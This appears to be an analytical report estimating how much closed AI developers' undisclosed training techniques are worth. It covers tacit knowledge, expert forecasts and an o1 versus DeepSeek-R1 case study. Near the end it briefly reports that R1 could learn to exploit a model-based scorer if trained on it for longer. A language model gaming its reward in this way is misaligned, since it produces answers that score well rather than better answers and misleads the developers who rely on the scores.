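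Releasing the code solves part of this problem. Hugging Face's model announcement, *SmolLM3*, links to the training settings and the exact data proportions. A team that runs the corrected software gets the right seeds without knowing they were ever wrong. But a team that writes its own software could make the same mistake, and it wouldn't learn how to notice the mistake from the corrected code.

SmolLM3's training run had another fault that would have been hard to find in advance. Training kept slowing down, even after the team had moved the data to local storage. The program that fed data to the chips built an index that grew with the number of training steps, which caused problems with shared memory. A short test would have built only a small index, so it probably would have looked normal.

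### Three ways to measure it

The number of failed runs per success is the easiest measure to collect, but it depends as much on hardware and ambition as on skill. Lost compute is more informative. If OPT's engineers had avoided every interruption, they would have finished 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast. SmolLM3's restart added about 9 per cent to its pre-training compute. Both figures are small beside some of the compute multipliers that researchers attribute to better methods. However, they cover only the failures that the teams noticed. If nobody had spotted the seed bug, the count of failed runs would have been lower and the model would have been worse. Closed developers could also have prevented such losses by running expensive experiments that they don't report.

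A controlled test would give several teams the same recipe, data and compute, and compare their scores. Some of the spread would be chance, so each team would also have to repeat its run. If the two sources of variation are independent, then:

variance between teams = variance due to skill + variance between reruns

If the scores had a standard deviation of 5 points across teams and 3 points across reruns, skill would account for a standard deviation of 4 points, because the variances subtract (25 − 9 = 16). Existing data isolate skill poorly. For example, the 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from the same developer also reflects differences in data, size and purpose.

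Staff movement is the closest equivalent to Collins's evidence. Dennis notes that early builders of cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator, often failed without a student of the inventor, even though the inventor's group had published many papers. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement of sapphire crystals that Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat. They succeeded only after scientists from Glasgow and Moscow visited each other.

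For AI, a researcher could measure how a developer's capability residual changes after it hires experienced staff from a rival, and compare that with the change at similar developers that made no such hires. But companies tend to hire when they are also buying chips, and new employees bring secrets as well as skill. People who leave fully open projects such as OLMo would make a cleaner test. Their old employer has published its methods, so if they still improve their new employer's models, the cause is more likely to be skill than secrets.

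Even this could miss knowledge that belongs to a group. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, describes the idea that an important form of tacit knowledge exists in a community and not in any one member. The British veterans of Los Alamos, for example, could list the bomb's components clearly, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't dissolve or react with. One or two hires might therefore bring little of what a large training team knows.

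### How quickly new teams learn

Many practitioners think a competent team can pick up these skills quickly. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pre-train a model like Llama 3. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that one researcher reproduced the main stages of post-training within weeks on a single machine, using an open recipe based mainly on SmolLM3's.

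Both examples involve methods that were already well documented, and older skills tend to get easier. Dennis describes how PCR, a method of copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Laboratories now buy a machine for it. Large training runs have changed similarly. About a third of OPT's restarts were manual. Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on some 16,000 chips and had 419 failures in 54 days, but automatic systems handled 99 per cent of them. Engineers also teach what they have learned. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, spends about 30 minutes of a course at Argonne National Laboratory on starting a run and about 60 on keeping it going.

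New companies are stronger evidence because they have competed near the frontier. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and xAI all started in 2023, and by early 2025 DeepSeek had released R1 and xAI had released Grok 3. But xAI's founders came from companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so its speed is what we would expect if people carry tacit knowledge between employers. DeepSeek's speed is harder to explain this way because it recruited largely from Chinese universities, although its parent company had years of experience with large computing clusters. The successes are also a biased sample, because start-ups that never learned to train a good model attract little attention.

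Practice takes compute, so better-funded developers can build up skill faster. Hugging Face says that a team training a model every quarter will improve much faster than one training a model every year, and gives Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of teams that release often.

The speed at which open developers catch up limits how much tacit knowledge can matter. The Soviet and British bomb projects took longer than the Manhattan Project, whereas the best open-weight developers match closed models within three to eight months on most measures. Reproductions of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning took only about two months. When a method has been described in reasonable detail, a lack of tacit knowledge probably delays a good team by a few months at most. The delay could be longer for very large training runs, where there have been few public attempts.

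### Skill that anyone can rent

AI agents could make skill in training models less necessary, as the machine did for PCR. The 2026 evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's agents couldn't match a published method even when given the paper, much like the laboratories that tried to build lasers from publications. But the best agents in Prime Intellect's contest retested results when a retest was warranted, a kind of judgement that researchers usually learn from experience.

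If a model has this judgement, every customer can use it, including a new company with no experienced staff. An agent that reads a whole codebase might also have found SmolLM3's identical seeds before the run began. But access is unequal, because Anthropic filters some requests for help with pre-training and a closed developer can use models it hasn't released. A closed developer could also train an agent on its own records of failed runs, which would make its engineers' experience available throughout the company but not to outsiders.

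The agents in these tests could also try ideas repeatedly and see the result each time. Faults like SmolLM3's can take a trillion tokens to show up, so neither people nor agents get much practice at finding them.

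## Expert judgement and forecasts about undisclosed techniques

Employees of closed developers know some of what their companies keep secret, so researchers could ask them how much it is worth. Structured elicitation is a method of questioning experts that expresses their opinions as numbers, which analysts can combine and later check. No published survey seems to have asked experts directly about the value of undisclosed training techniques, so the evidence comes from a few essays and from forecasts on related questions.

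### How structured elicitation works

In an expert elicitation, the organisers first define a quantity so exactly that two experts who knew the same facts would give the same answer. "How many times as much compute would the best public recipe need to match GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark?" comes much closer to that standard than "How good are OpenAI's secrets?", which is too vague. The organisers then choose experts, ask each for a range of values, combine the ranges, and score the experts on questions with known answers.

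*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a large current example, known as LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its 339 experts about once a month and pays them about $167 per survey. For many questions, each expert gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. An expert whose 25th percentile is 9 sees a one-in-four chance that the true value will be below 9.

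The team fits a curve to each expert's three numbers and averages the curves. The spread of the result has two sources:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts

Across the LEAP questions that collect ranges, the first source accounts for 49 per cent of the variance and the second for 51 per cent, so a survey that collected only best guesses would miss about half of the uncertainty.

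The method of combining experts' answers can change the result. Suppose three experts think a company's secret techniques multiply its effective compute by 2, 3 and 20. The median is 3, the geometric mean is about 5 and the ordinary average is about 8. If only the third expert has seen those techniques, all three summaries are too low.

The Brier score is a common scoring rule for yes-or-no questions. It is calculated as (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49.

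Forecasters' record on AI is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions. Subject experts were about as accurate as people with a strong forecasting record, and both groups underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that typical forecasts were close to the actual results on most benchmarks related to AI research.

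All these questions had public answers. Organisers could test how well people judge secrets by asking about former secrets, such as how long OpenAI had the method behind o1 before it released the model.

### Who could answer

Confidentiality agreements stop employees from describing what they know, and even a numerical estimate of the gap could help a rival decide where to look. Employees also have a stake in the answer, because a high estimate supports their company's valuation, while a low one makes the company look less like a target for spies.

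Employees of frontier labs may not know what their rivals know. According to one second-hand account, OpenAI wrongly assumed that other companies already knew about using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. An OpenAI employee who shared that belief would have greatly underestimated the value of the secret.

LEAP had trouble recruiting employees of leading AI developers, who made up 18 per cent of the experts it invited but only 8 per cent of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave these employees' answers extra weight to compensate. But weighting can't recover the opinions of employees who declined, and they may hold the most confidential information.

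Another panel, described in Q16 PBC's *Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment* (2026), asks that its members not work at any of the labs they assess. This avoids conflicts of interest, but the remaining experts have to judge undisclosed techniques mainly from published results.

Those results are the same scores and release dates that other methods use. If 50 outsiders each conclude that undisclosed techniques matter little because open models are only months behind, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the measured lag itself.

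LEAP offers weak evidence that industry employees don't know of very valuable secrets. If they did, we might expect them to forecast faster progress than economists or policy experts, but Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the groups. The evidence is weak because only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

### An estimate of 2.5 months

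The nearest thing to a direct estimate comes from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Shlegeris imagines choosing between a job at a frontier company and a crystal ball that reveals everything Shlegeris would otherwise learn over the next n months. Shlegeris would be indifferent at about n = 2.5, and says the median view among company staff asked informally was similar.

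The essay ranks three kinds of inside information but doesn't give a number for each. Shlegeris considers knowledge of safety work the most important. Outsiders know very little about how companies train a model's character or combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. Employees can also see how their colleagues react to evidence that a model is misbehaving.

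Knowledge of new models' capabilities comes second. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for ten months. Shlegeris thinks competition has since shortened these delays.

Algorithms and architecture come last. Shlegeris names a few secrets that mattered, including reasoning models and the Chinchilla rule, which OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published it. But Shlegeris doubts that companies have many more, because open-weight models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data. In a footnote, Shlegeris concedes that distillation makes open developers' algorithms look better than they are.

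The 2.5-month figure measures how useful the information is for making AI safe, not for training a model. A new optimizer could be very useful to a rival company while barely helping a safety researcher. Shlegeris also often talks to company staff and hears rumours, so a team relying only on published papers would be further behind.

If public methods were 2.5 months behind, the effect on training would be modest, equivalent to having about 1.3 times less compute if efficiency improves threefold each year, or about 1.6 times less if it improves tenfold. Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to shrink for now, but to grow if one company gets far enough ahead to stop releasing its best models.

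### Aschenbrenner's prediction

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that secrets would become far more valuable and that, within a few years, algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times as large.

Aschenbrenner's prediction starts from an estimate that algorithms become about 3.2 times (half an order of magnitude) as efficient each year. At that rate, a company with a two-year lead has algorithms 10 times as efficient as its competitors', and a four-year lead increases this to 100 times. He expected leads of that length because the top companies had stopped publishing and were making nearly all the important discoveries. He also expected that these companies would run short of internet text and need a new method, probably involving reinforcement learning or synthetic data. Developers without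 that method would be unable to make further progress, however many chips they had.

Aschenbrenner was right that such a method was coming. OpenAI released o1 three months later, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning training cuts the pre-training compute needed by a factor of ten. But DeepSeek published its own version only about four months after o1. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a lead of three to eight months corresponds to a factor of 1.3 to 2.2.

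*Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) marks as wrong the prediction that open models would fade and secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting advantage. The verdict would return to "open", meaning undecided, if open models' lag behind closed ones rose above about 18 months for two generations in a row. One commenter on the scorecard objected that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly believed in the closed companies' advantage.

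The best defence of Aschenbrenner's prediction is that it was conditional. He wrote that secrets would be worth that much if American companies protected them, and warned that they were already leaking. Rivals could therefore have caught up quickly because valuable secrets leaked. The condition also makes the prediction hard to test, because a wide gap would confirm it and a narrow one could be blamed on leaks. DeepSeek's own inventions show that leaks do not fully explain how rivals caught up.

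The scorecard replies that a closed model's developer has no lasting advantage if rivals can cheaply distil the model. This is a good argument about commercial and military advantage, but it is less relevant to the knowledge gap.

### The argument from Llama 3.1

Others concluded from Llama 3.1 405B that closed developers had few valuable secret methods. Meta released the model in July 2024 with a detailed report on its conventional training process. In online discussions later that year, people reasoned that Meta had used about as much compute as the leading companies and had come close to their results, whereas much better methods should have put those companies far ahead. One participant thought any secret methods improved on published ones by at most a factor of two.

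Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reached a similar view from Tencent's open-weight Hunyuan-Large, writing that competence was everywhere and compute made the difference.

The argument from Llama has the advantage of mostly not needing to correct for a large difference in compute, as most comparisons between open and closed models must. On the index that Raschka uses, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at its release.

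However, the comparison covers only released models. When Llama 3.1 came out, OpenAI had been working on o1's method for at least eight months, and nothing in its public models' scores revealed this. DeepSeek-R1, the first open-weight model to reach o1's level, was 130 days behind on the same index. The people making the argument knew about o1 by then and admitted that they couldn't tell how much compute its training saved.

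Llama 3.1 is therefore good evidence that pre-training secrets were worth little in mid-2024. It couldn't rule out a valuable secret still in development, and there was one, but it stayed secret for months rather than the years Aschenbrenner expected.

### What forecasters have predicted instead

LEAP's closest question is about the gap in scores between closed and open-weight models. In autumn 2025, the organisers asked what the best model of each kind would score on average across SWE-bench Verified, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath's two sets of problems.

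| Date | Closed (experts' median) | Open-weight (experts' median) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (actual) | 30.0 | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| End of 2025 | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| End of 2027 | 50 | 37 | 13 |
| End of 2030 | 70 | 53 | 17 |

The forecast levels already look too low. In the US government's tests in spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 63 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Closed models would therefore need to average only 29 per cent on the two FrontierMath sets to reach the level forecast for the end of 2027. The forecast gap between open and closed models looks more accurate so far, as DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus by an average of 11 points on SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-2.

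The experts' reasons show that their forecasts combine the effect of secret techniques with other causes. Those who expected a wide gap cited computing budgets, private data, research staff and the chance that a company would keep a new architecture secret. Those who expected a narrow gap cited distillation, shared research and saturated benchmarks. Two experts could both predict a 15-point gap even if one attributed it to secret techniques and the other to chips.

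Researchers could separate these reasons by also asking each expert how large the gap would be if every closed developer had published its methods a year earlier. The difference between an expert's two answers would be that expert's estimate of how much of the gap comes from undisclosed methods.

LEAP's later surveys covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes one on AI-driven research, company valuations, hiring and infrastructure. The scorecard cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers for its forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, but that survey also contains no estimate of what companies know.

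Public forecasting sites have hosted broader questions, some too vague to use. Traders on *Will opensource AI win through 2025* disagreed about what counted as open source. The organiser considered settling the question at 25 per cent, then at 5 per cent, but finally used the market price.

A precisely worded forecast may still not measure the knowledge gap. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) gives a 13 per cent chance that an open-weight model will lead a major overall ranking for at least a quarter of the days in 2027. The terms are clear and even specify that a tie counts as half a day. But a closed developer could change the outcome by releasing the weights of its best model without disclosing how it was trained.

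### A question that saturation can settle

*Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* is a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. It closes at the end of 2026 and resolves "yes" if the best open-weight model scores no more than 7 points below the best model of any kind on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

When the question opened, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 59.4 per cent and Llama 3.1 405B had 51.1 per cent, a gap of 8.3 points. Traders later reported gaps of 4.2 and then 11.1 points. In August 2025 the market probability of "yes" was 49 per cent.

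The benchmark's ceiling makes "yes" increasingly likely, regardless of what closed developers know. The original gap was 0.34 in log-odds. If that gap in log-odds stayed the same while the best closed model rose to 94 per cent, the open model would score about 92 per cent, only about 2 points lower.

In a similar case, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond even though it was about eight months behind the frontier overall.

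One trader anticipated this problem, pointing out that saturation would almost always produce a "yes", and suggested averaging over leading benchmarks, but another thought "leading" was too ambiguous. Forecasters on Metaculus, another prediction site, also expected saturation. The page for romeodean's *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (2024) links to a forecast of 98.1 per cent for GPQA Diamond in 2026. If that is right, an open-weight model needs only 91.1 per cent to settle the bet.

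### Scoring a trend line

In June 2026, Dborin drew a line through the shrinking lag that reached zero on 3 December 2026. That forecast can be scored against two simple alternatives, which are the 3.4-month lag that *How far behind is open-source AI?* recorded in mid-June, assuming no change, and Dborin's own average across 18 measures.

| Forecast for 3 December 2026 | Predicted lag (months) | Error against Raschka's 3.1 months |
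|---|---|---|
| Trend line on the main index | 0 | 3.1 |
| No change since June | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Average of 18 measures | Just under 5 | Just under 2 |

The forecast that assumed no change was the most accurate, and the trend line was the least accurate. The comparison is imperfect because Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index. The result also depends on the day chosen. The June figure describes GLM-5.2 at its launch, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its launch in November, so the lag may have shrunk somewhat, but it didn't reach zero.

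Dborin had already found that open models' lag on coding had shrunk from 15 months to only a month or two, while their lag on most other measures had grown moderately. This is a reason to distrust the line, which is a forecast for all fields based on rapid progress in one. Extending the same line past zero would also have put open models several months ahead by the end of 2027.

### A better question

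A useful question would ask about the techniques themselves and have an answer that someone could measure. For example:

> A named closed developer trains a new model with 10²⁴ FLOP, using the methods behind the best model it was selling on 31 December 2026 and starting from a shared pool of raw data. Three outside teams start from the same pool and use only methods that were public on that date. How many times the developer's compute will the most efficient team need to match the new model's score on a private test? Give your 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The question is void if an auditor has not reported the ratio by the end of 2028.

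Naming the developer and the date keeps the target fixed as secrets leak. Training a new model means outsiders don't have to match a frontier budget. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 700,000 H100-hours, half as many as the Allen Institute used for its largest Olmo 3 reasoning model. A second comparison at 10²³ FLOP would show whether the advantage grows with scale. The FLOP count has to include reinforcement learning and generating any synthetic data, or a team could hide compute there.

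The shared pool separates skill at choosing and cleaning data from ownership of it. Interconnects suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. The pool excludes this feedback because the advantage depends largely on having the users. The outside teams also must not train on closed models' outputs, since that would let them borrow the techniques in question.

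The test needs private tasks, so that the answers have not leaked, and the developer's new model should score between about 30 and 70 per cent on them, so that scores are not saturated. Both sides get the same token limit per answer. The outside teams train models of several sizes, and the auditor uses the results to estimate how much compute they would need to match the developer's score. Using the best result from three teams reduces the chance of mistaking one team's poor execution for evidence that the developer has a valuable secret.

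Using the auditor's measurement also means that the question doesn't have to be resolved by a later vote of the panel, as some LEAP questions are. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its report after confusing predictions of the panel's future opinion with predictions of events.

Employees could answer questions about companies other than their own, which would draw on their experience without asking them to reveal their employer's advantage. The hardest part would be finding a developer willing to take part. A developer with little to hide is more likely to agree, so forecasters should expect the test to find a lower ratio than it would at a typical closed developer.

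## Why the methods disagree, shown on o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and kept its training method secret. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights and a paper about its training. For this pair, the methods for estimating the knowledge gap give results ranging from a lag of more than 11 months to a tenfold efficiency advantage for DeepSeek.

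### What the two companies disclosed

OpenAI has said little about how it trains its o-series models. Stanford CRFM quotes the company as saying that it uses "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", which means that the models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning improves that reasoning. OpenAI also named broad types of training data, but did not disclose the rewards or the size of the models.

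DeepSeek's January paper named the algorithm, described the rewards and listed the training stages. The revised version, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Nature published in September 2025, adds the learning rate, the number of practice questions in each subject and many other settings. For example, the team trained R1-Zero, the version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps. At step 8,200 it doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and the scores jumped.

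DeepSeek also raised the limit on how far one round of training can change a token's probability. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, it set this limit at 1,000 per cent instead of the usual 20 per cent. According to the revised paper, this setting is crucial. The DAPO team had found in March 2025 that a higher limit helped, though it raised the limit only to 28 per cent. Outsiders had therefore worked out the direction of the change about six months before DeepSeek published the value.

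The revised paper also gives scores after each stage, which are the nearest thing to an ablation study for this pair.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1: first fine-tuning | R1: first reinforcement learning | R1: second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
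| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Reinforcement learning alone raised R1-Zero's AIME score by 62 points, from 15.6 per cent. The final R1, which went through extra training stages, scored two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME but lower on GPQA. On code editing and general requests, the extra stages produced most of the improvement. The part of the recipe that did most to close the gap with o1 therefore varies by test, and nobody outside OpenAI can make the same stage-by-stage comparison for o1.

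### A lag of 4 months, 11 months or 13 months

The 4.3-month lag between o1-preview and R1 is the time between their release dates. It is the same for every benchmark on which R1 matched o1-preview, so those benchmarks aren't independent measurements of the lag. The benchmarks on which R1 scored lower are more informative.

One of them is WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model on this test but did not catch up with the closed models. DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 did better but still fell short of o1. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then roughly matched DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open model had matched it.

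The lag on WeirdML was therefore at least 11 months and still growing. An average that covers only cases where an open model has caught up would leave it out. The analysis's conclusions are tentative because they rest on very little data, but Llama 3.1 405B had also been slow to catch up on this test, taking more than a year to match GPT-4.

Both companies also had their methods before the public saw them. OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, according to Buck Shlegeris. DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to write some of the training data for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it built the released R1, according to the V3 report as quoted by Stanford CRFM. V3 came out in December 2024, so DeepSeek had a working reasoning model at most about 13 months after OpenAI did. For the first ten of those months, OpenAI had not yet shown outsiders that the approach worked.

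### A tenth of the compute

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. On tests where the two models score about the same, DeepSeek therefore appears to have been ten times as efficient. R1 came out 4.3 months later, but shared progress of 3.5-fold a year accounts for a factor of only 1.6 over that time. That leaves a multiplier of about 6 in DeepSeek's favour.

The R1 figure is reliable because DeepSeek published the size of V3 and of its training data, and the additional training for R1 took only about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as V3. The o1 figure is a guess that Epoch AI itself calls speculative. It assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reasoning training.

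Epoch AI has estimated GPT-4o's compute from benchmark scores. If the o1 figure is based on that estimate, it doesn't show any efficiency advantage OpenAI had in training GPT-4o.

If "speculative" means the same here as in Epoch AI's database, where such estimates can be off by a factor of 31 in either direction, o1 could have used anywhere from a third of R1's training compute to about 300 times as much. We therefore can't tell from the residual which company trained more efficiently.

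### Eleven upstream points against one

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored o3, a later OpenAI model, instead of o1. R1 earned 11 of the 34 upstream points and o3 earned one. Wan and colleagues appear to list OpenAI among the companies that disclose their training stages and objectives, but the company report on OpenAI has a zero for both. Adding those two points would raise o3's upstream score to three.

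R1's score also depends on when it was scored. Five of its 11 points draw partly on the Nature version, including those for the length of training and how compute was divided between stages. With only the January paper and the V3 report, R1 might have scored as low as six, although those two documents were enough for outsiders to start rebuilding the method.

The European Open Source AI Index, a separate assessment, found no training code for R1 and no proper documentation of its data. Neither index can measure how much OpenAI keeps secret.

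### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, R1's scores would overstate what DeepSeek could do with its own methods.

In the Nature version, Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They add that DeepSeek did not intentionally include such text in the "cooldown", the last part of pre-training.

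For the later stages, they name DeepSeek's own models as the main sources. R1-Zero wrote the reasoning for the first worked examples, and V3 and human annotators tidied it up. An intermediate version of R1 wrote about 600,000 of the roughly 800,000 examples in the second round of fine-tuning, and some of the rest came from V3's fine-tuning data.

This account leaves some questions open. The January paper said the team had tried "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers" for the first examples, but didn't name the models. The revised paper doesn't say where all of V3's fine-tuning data came from. DeepSeek's policy page also mentions licensed datasets, which is hard to reconcile with training on only web pages and e-books unless the e-books were licensed or the page refers to other models. Outsiders can't answer these questions because DeepSeek hasn't released the data.

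Epoch AI describes a method of looking for evidence in the models' writing, which identifies the words and phrases each model overuses and groups models with similar habits. The results could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek. A model could also pick up OpenAI models' habits from web pages containing text they wrote, so the method can't distinguish deliberate copying from accidental exposure.

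R1-Zero offers better evidence about how much borrowing mattered. It gained its 62 points on AIME without any worked examples in post-training. V3's pre-training may have made this easier, since Guo and colleagues say the data contained a lot of written reasoning. But DeepSeek had finished V3 by December 2024, so most of the OpenAI text on those web pages probably came from models older than o1. V3 could have learned facts and ways of presenting an answer from that text, but it probably didn't learn o1's way of reasoning. Borrowed text probably helped R1 somewhat without giving DeepSeek the method behind o1.

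Reproductions support this view, since outsiders rebuilt R1-Zero's reinforcement learning in about two months using a different base model. So does an expert's comment in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) that pure reinforcement learning can clearly produce very high performance.

### The results side by side

| Method | What is measured | Result | Implied size of the gap | Assumption carrying most weight |
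|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag, several benchmarks | Time until an open model matched o1-preview | 4.3 months | About 4 months | These tests represent general ability |
| Lag, WeirdML | The same, on unfamiliar coding tasks | No match after 11 months | More than 11 months | These 19 tasks represent general ability |
| Lag between internal versions | Time between OpenAI and DeepSeek having a working method | At most about 13 months | Up to 13 months | OpenAI had o1's method ten months before the preview |
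| Capability residual | Compute used to reach similar scores | R1 used a tenth as much | None; DeepSeek looks 6 to 10 times as efficient | o1 was GPT-4o plus a little extra training |
| Transparency index | Upstream facts that each company disclosed | R1 11 of 34, o3 1 of 34 | No size | Outsiders don't know what OpenAI withholds |
| Scores by stage | What each part of R1's recipe added | 62 points on AIME from reinforcement learning alone | No size, because o1's stages are secret | OpenAI's stages resemble DeepSeek's |
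| Reproduction | Time outsiders took to rebuild R1-Zero's method | About 2 months | About 2 months, for details DeepSeek left out | The base model did not supply the skill |
| Expert reaction | Opinion on whether the public method is enough | It is, for very high performance | Small | Experts can judge without knowing o1's method |

The accounting identity would add little to this table, because it combines the lag with the same uncertain compute estimates.

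### Where the disagreements come from

The lag measures how long DeepSeek took to catch up, while the residual compares the two companies after it had done so. By then both knew how to train a reasoning model, so the benefit of that method cancels out. A comparison of o1-preview with the best open model in October 2024 would have included that benefit, which Epoch AI roughly estimated at a factor of ten. OpenAI could therefore have had a very valuable secret in October and no measurable advantage by late January. The transparency index counts what a company has said in public, not what its rivals know.

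The estimates of 4.3 months and more than 11 differ because they use different benchmarks. R1 was trained on 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and 17,000 programming-contest problems. A program can check all of these answers quickly, and the training closely resembles tests such as AIME and GPQA. Guo and colleagues say they did not use reinforcement learning extensively on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. As a result, R1 was not much better than V3 at such work. WeirdML is closer to software engineering than to a maths competition, because a model has to write working code and improve it over five rounds. R1's shortfall on WeirdML may therefore come as much from slow evaluation as from anything OpenAI knew that DeepSeek didn't.

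Comparing compute has problems beyond the guess about o1. About 95 per cent of R1's chip-hours went into V3, so the residual mostly compares V3 with GPT-4o, but the secret behind o1 was in the later training. For that stage, DeepSeek reports using 512 H800 chips for about 12 days, plus 5,000 chip-hours to create data, for a total of 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. Comparing this with OpenAI's reasoning training would be much more relevant than comparing total compute, but OpenAI has published no figure for it.

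A model's score also depends on how much compute it uses to answer. When the team had R1-Zero answer each AIME question 16 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent. A considerably weaker model can therefore match a stronger one's score by making more attempts.

Borrowed capability affects the lag and the residual differently. Suppose that OpenAI's text on the web made DeepSeek's training three times as efficient. That is about what Epoch AI's guess for deliberate distillation implies, and it is probably too high for text collected by accident. Removing that benefit would reduce the residual from 10 to 3.3, still in DeepSeek's favour. It would lengthen the lag from 4.3 months to nearly eight if closed developers' effective compute was growing 50-fold a year. For this pair, the dispute over OpenAI's data matters a good deal to the lag, but it affects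 the residual much less than the guess about o1's compute does.

### What still applies to 2026 models

The lag still depends on the benchmark. In 2026, the best open-weight models are about 3 months behind closed frontier models on broad public indices and 8 to 10 months behind on private tests. As with R1, the lag is larger when the tasks are unfamiliar or take a long time to check.

Training compute has become harder to estimate. Epoch AI could make a guess for o1, but it has no estimate for GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. The assumption that post-training uses little compute is also out of date. Stanford CRFM quotes OpenAI as saying that it increased the compute for reinforcement learning by "an additional order of magnitude" for o3. If reasoning training used 5 per cent as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase would raise that to 50 per cent, assuming pre-training compute stayed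 the same.

Borrowing from closed models is now a larger issue than it was for R1. DeepSeek admitted only that its training data included web pages that happened to contain OpenAI's answers. In 2026, Anthropic accused several Chinese developers of deliberately collecting millions of exchanges with Claude. Correcting for borrowed capability was a minor adjustment for R1, but it could change the result for a 2026 model.

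The idea behind o1 spread unusually fast. OpenAI's announcement showed that the approach worked, and its one-sentence description was enough to suggest where to look. A company that already had a good base model could try it cheaply. Epoch AI also considers reasoning a much larger efficiency gain than most other innovations. Other companies therefore had strong reasons to put other work aside and copy it, and Anthropic reportedly needed only about two weeks to do so.

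A closed developer's advantage in 2026 is more likely to consist of many small improvements to data, practice tasks and software. No single announcement reveals these, and a rival can't tell from a higher score which ones to look for. Some also involve tasks that a program can't easily grade. When training R1, DeepSeek used a model to score answers to general requests. It did this only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer training R1 could learn to exploit the scoring instead of giving better answers. Methods that solve such problems should take longer to rediscover than o1's did, so 4.3 months is probably near the short end of how long a valuable secret lasts.

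R1 was also unusual because its weights and most of its method became public on the same day. The time open developers took to match o1 on mathematics was therefore also the time the public took to learn a way to do it. Those two lags now differ more, because fully open models, whose recipes anyone can follow, are much further behind closed models than the best open-weight models are.
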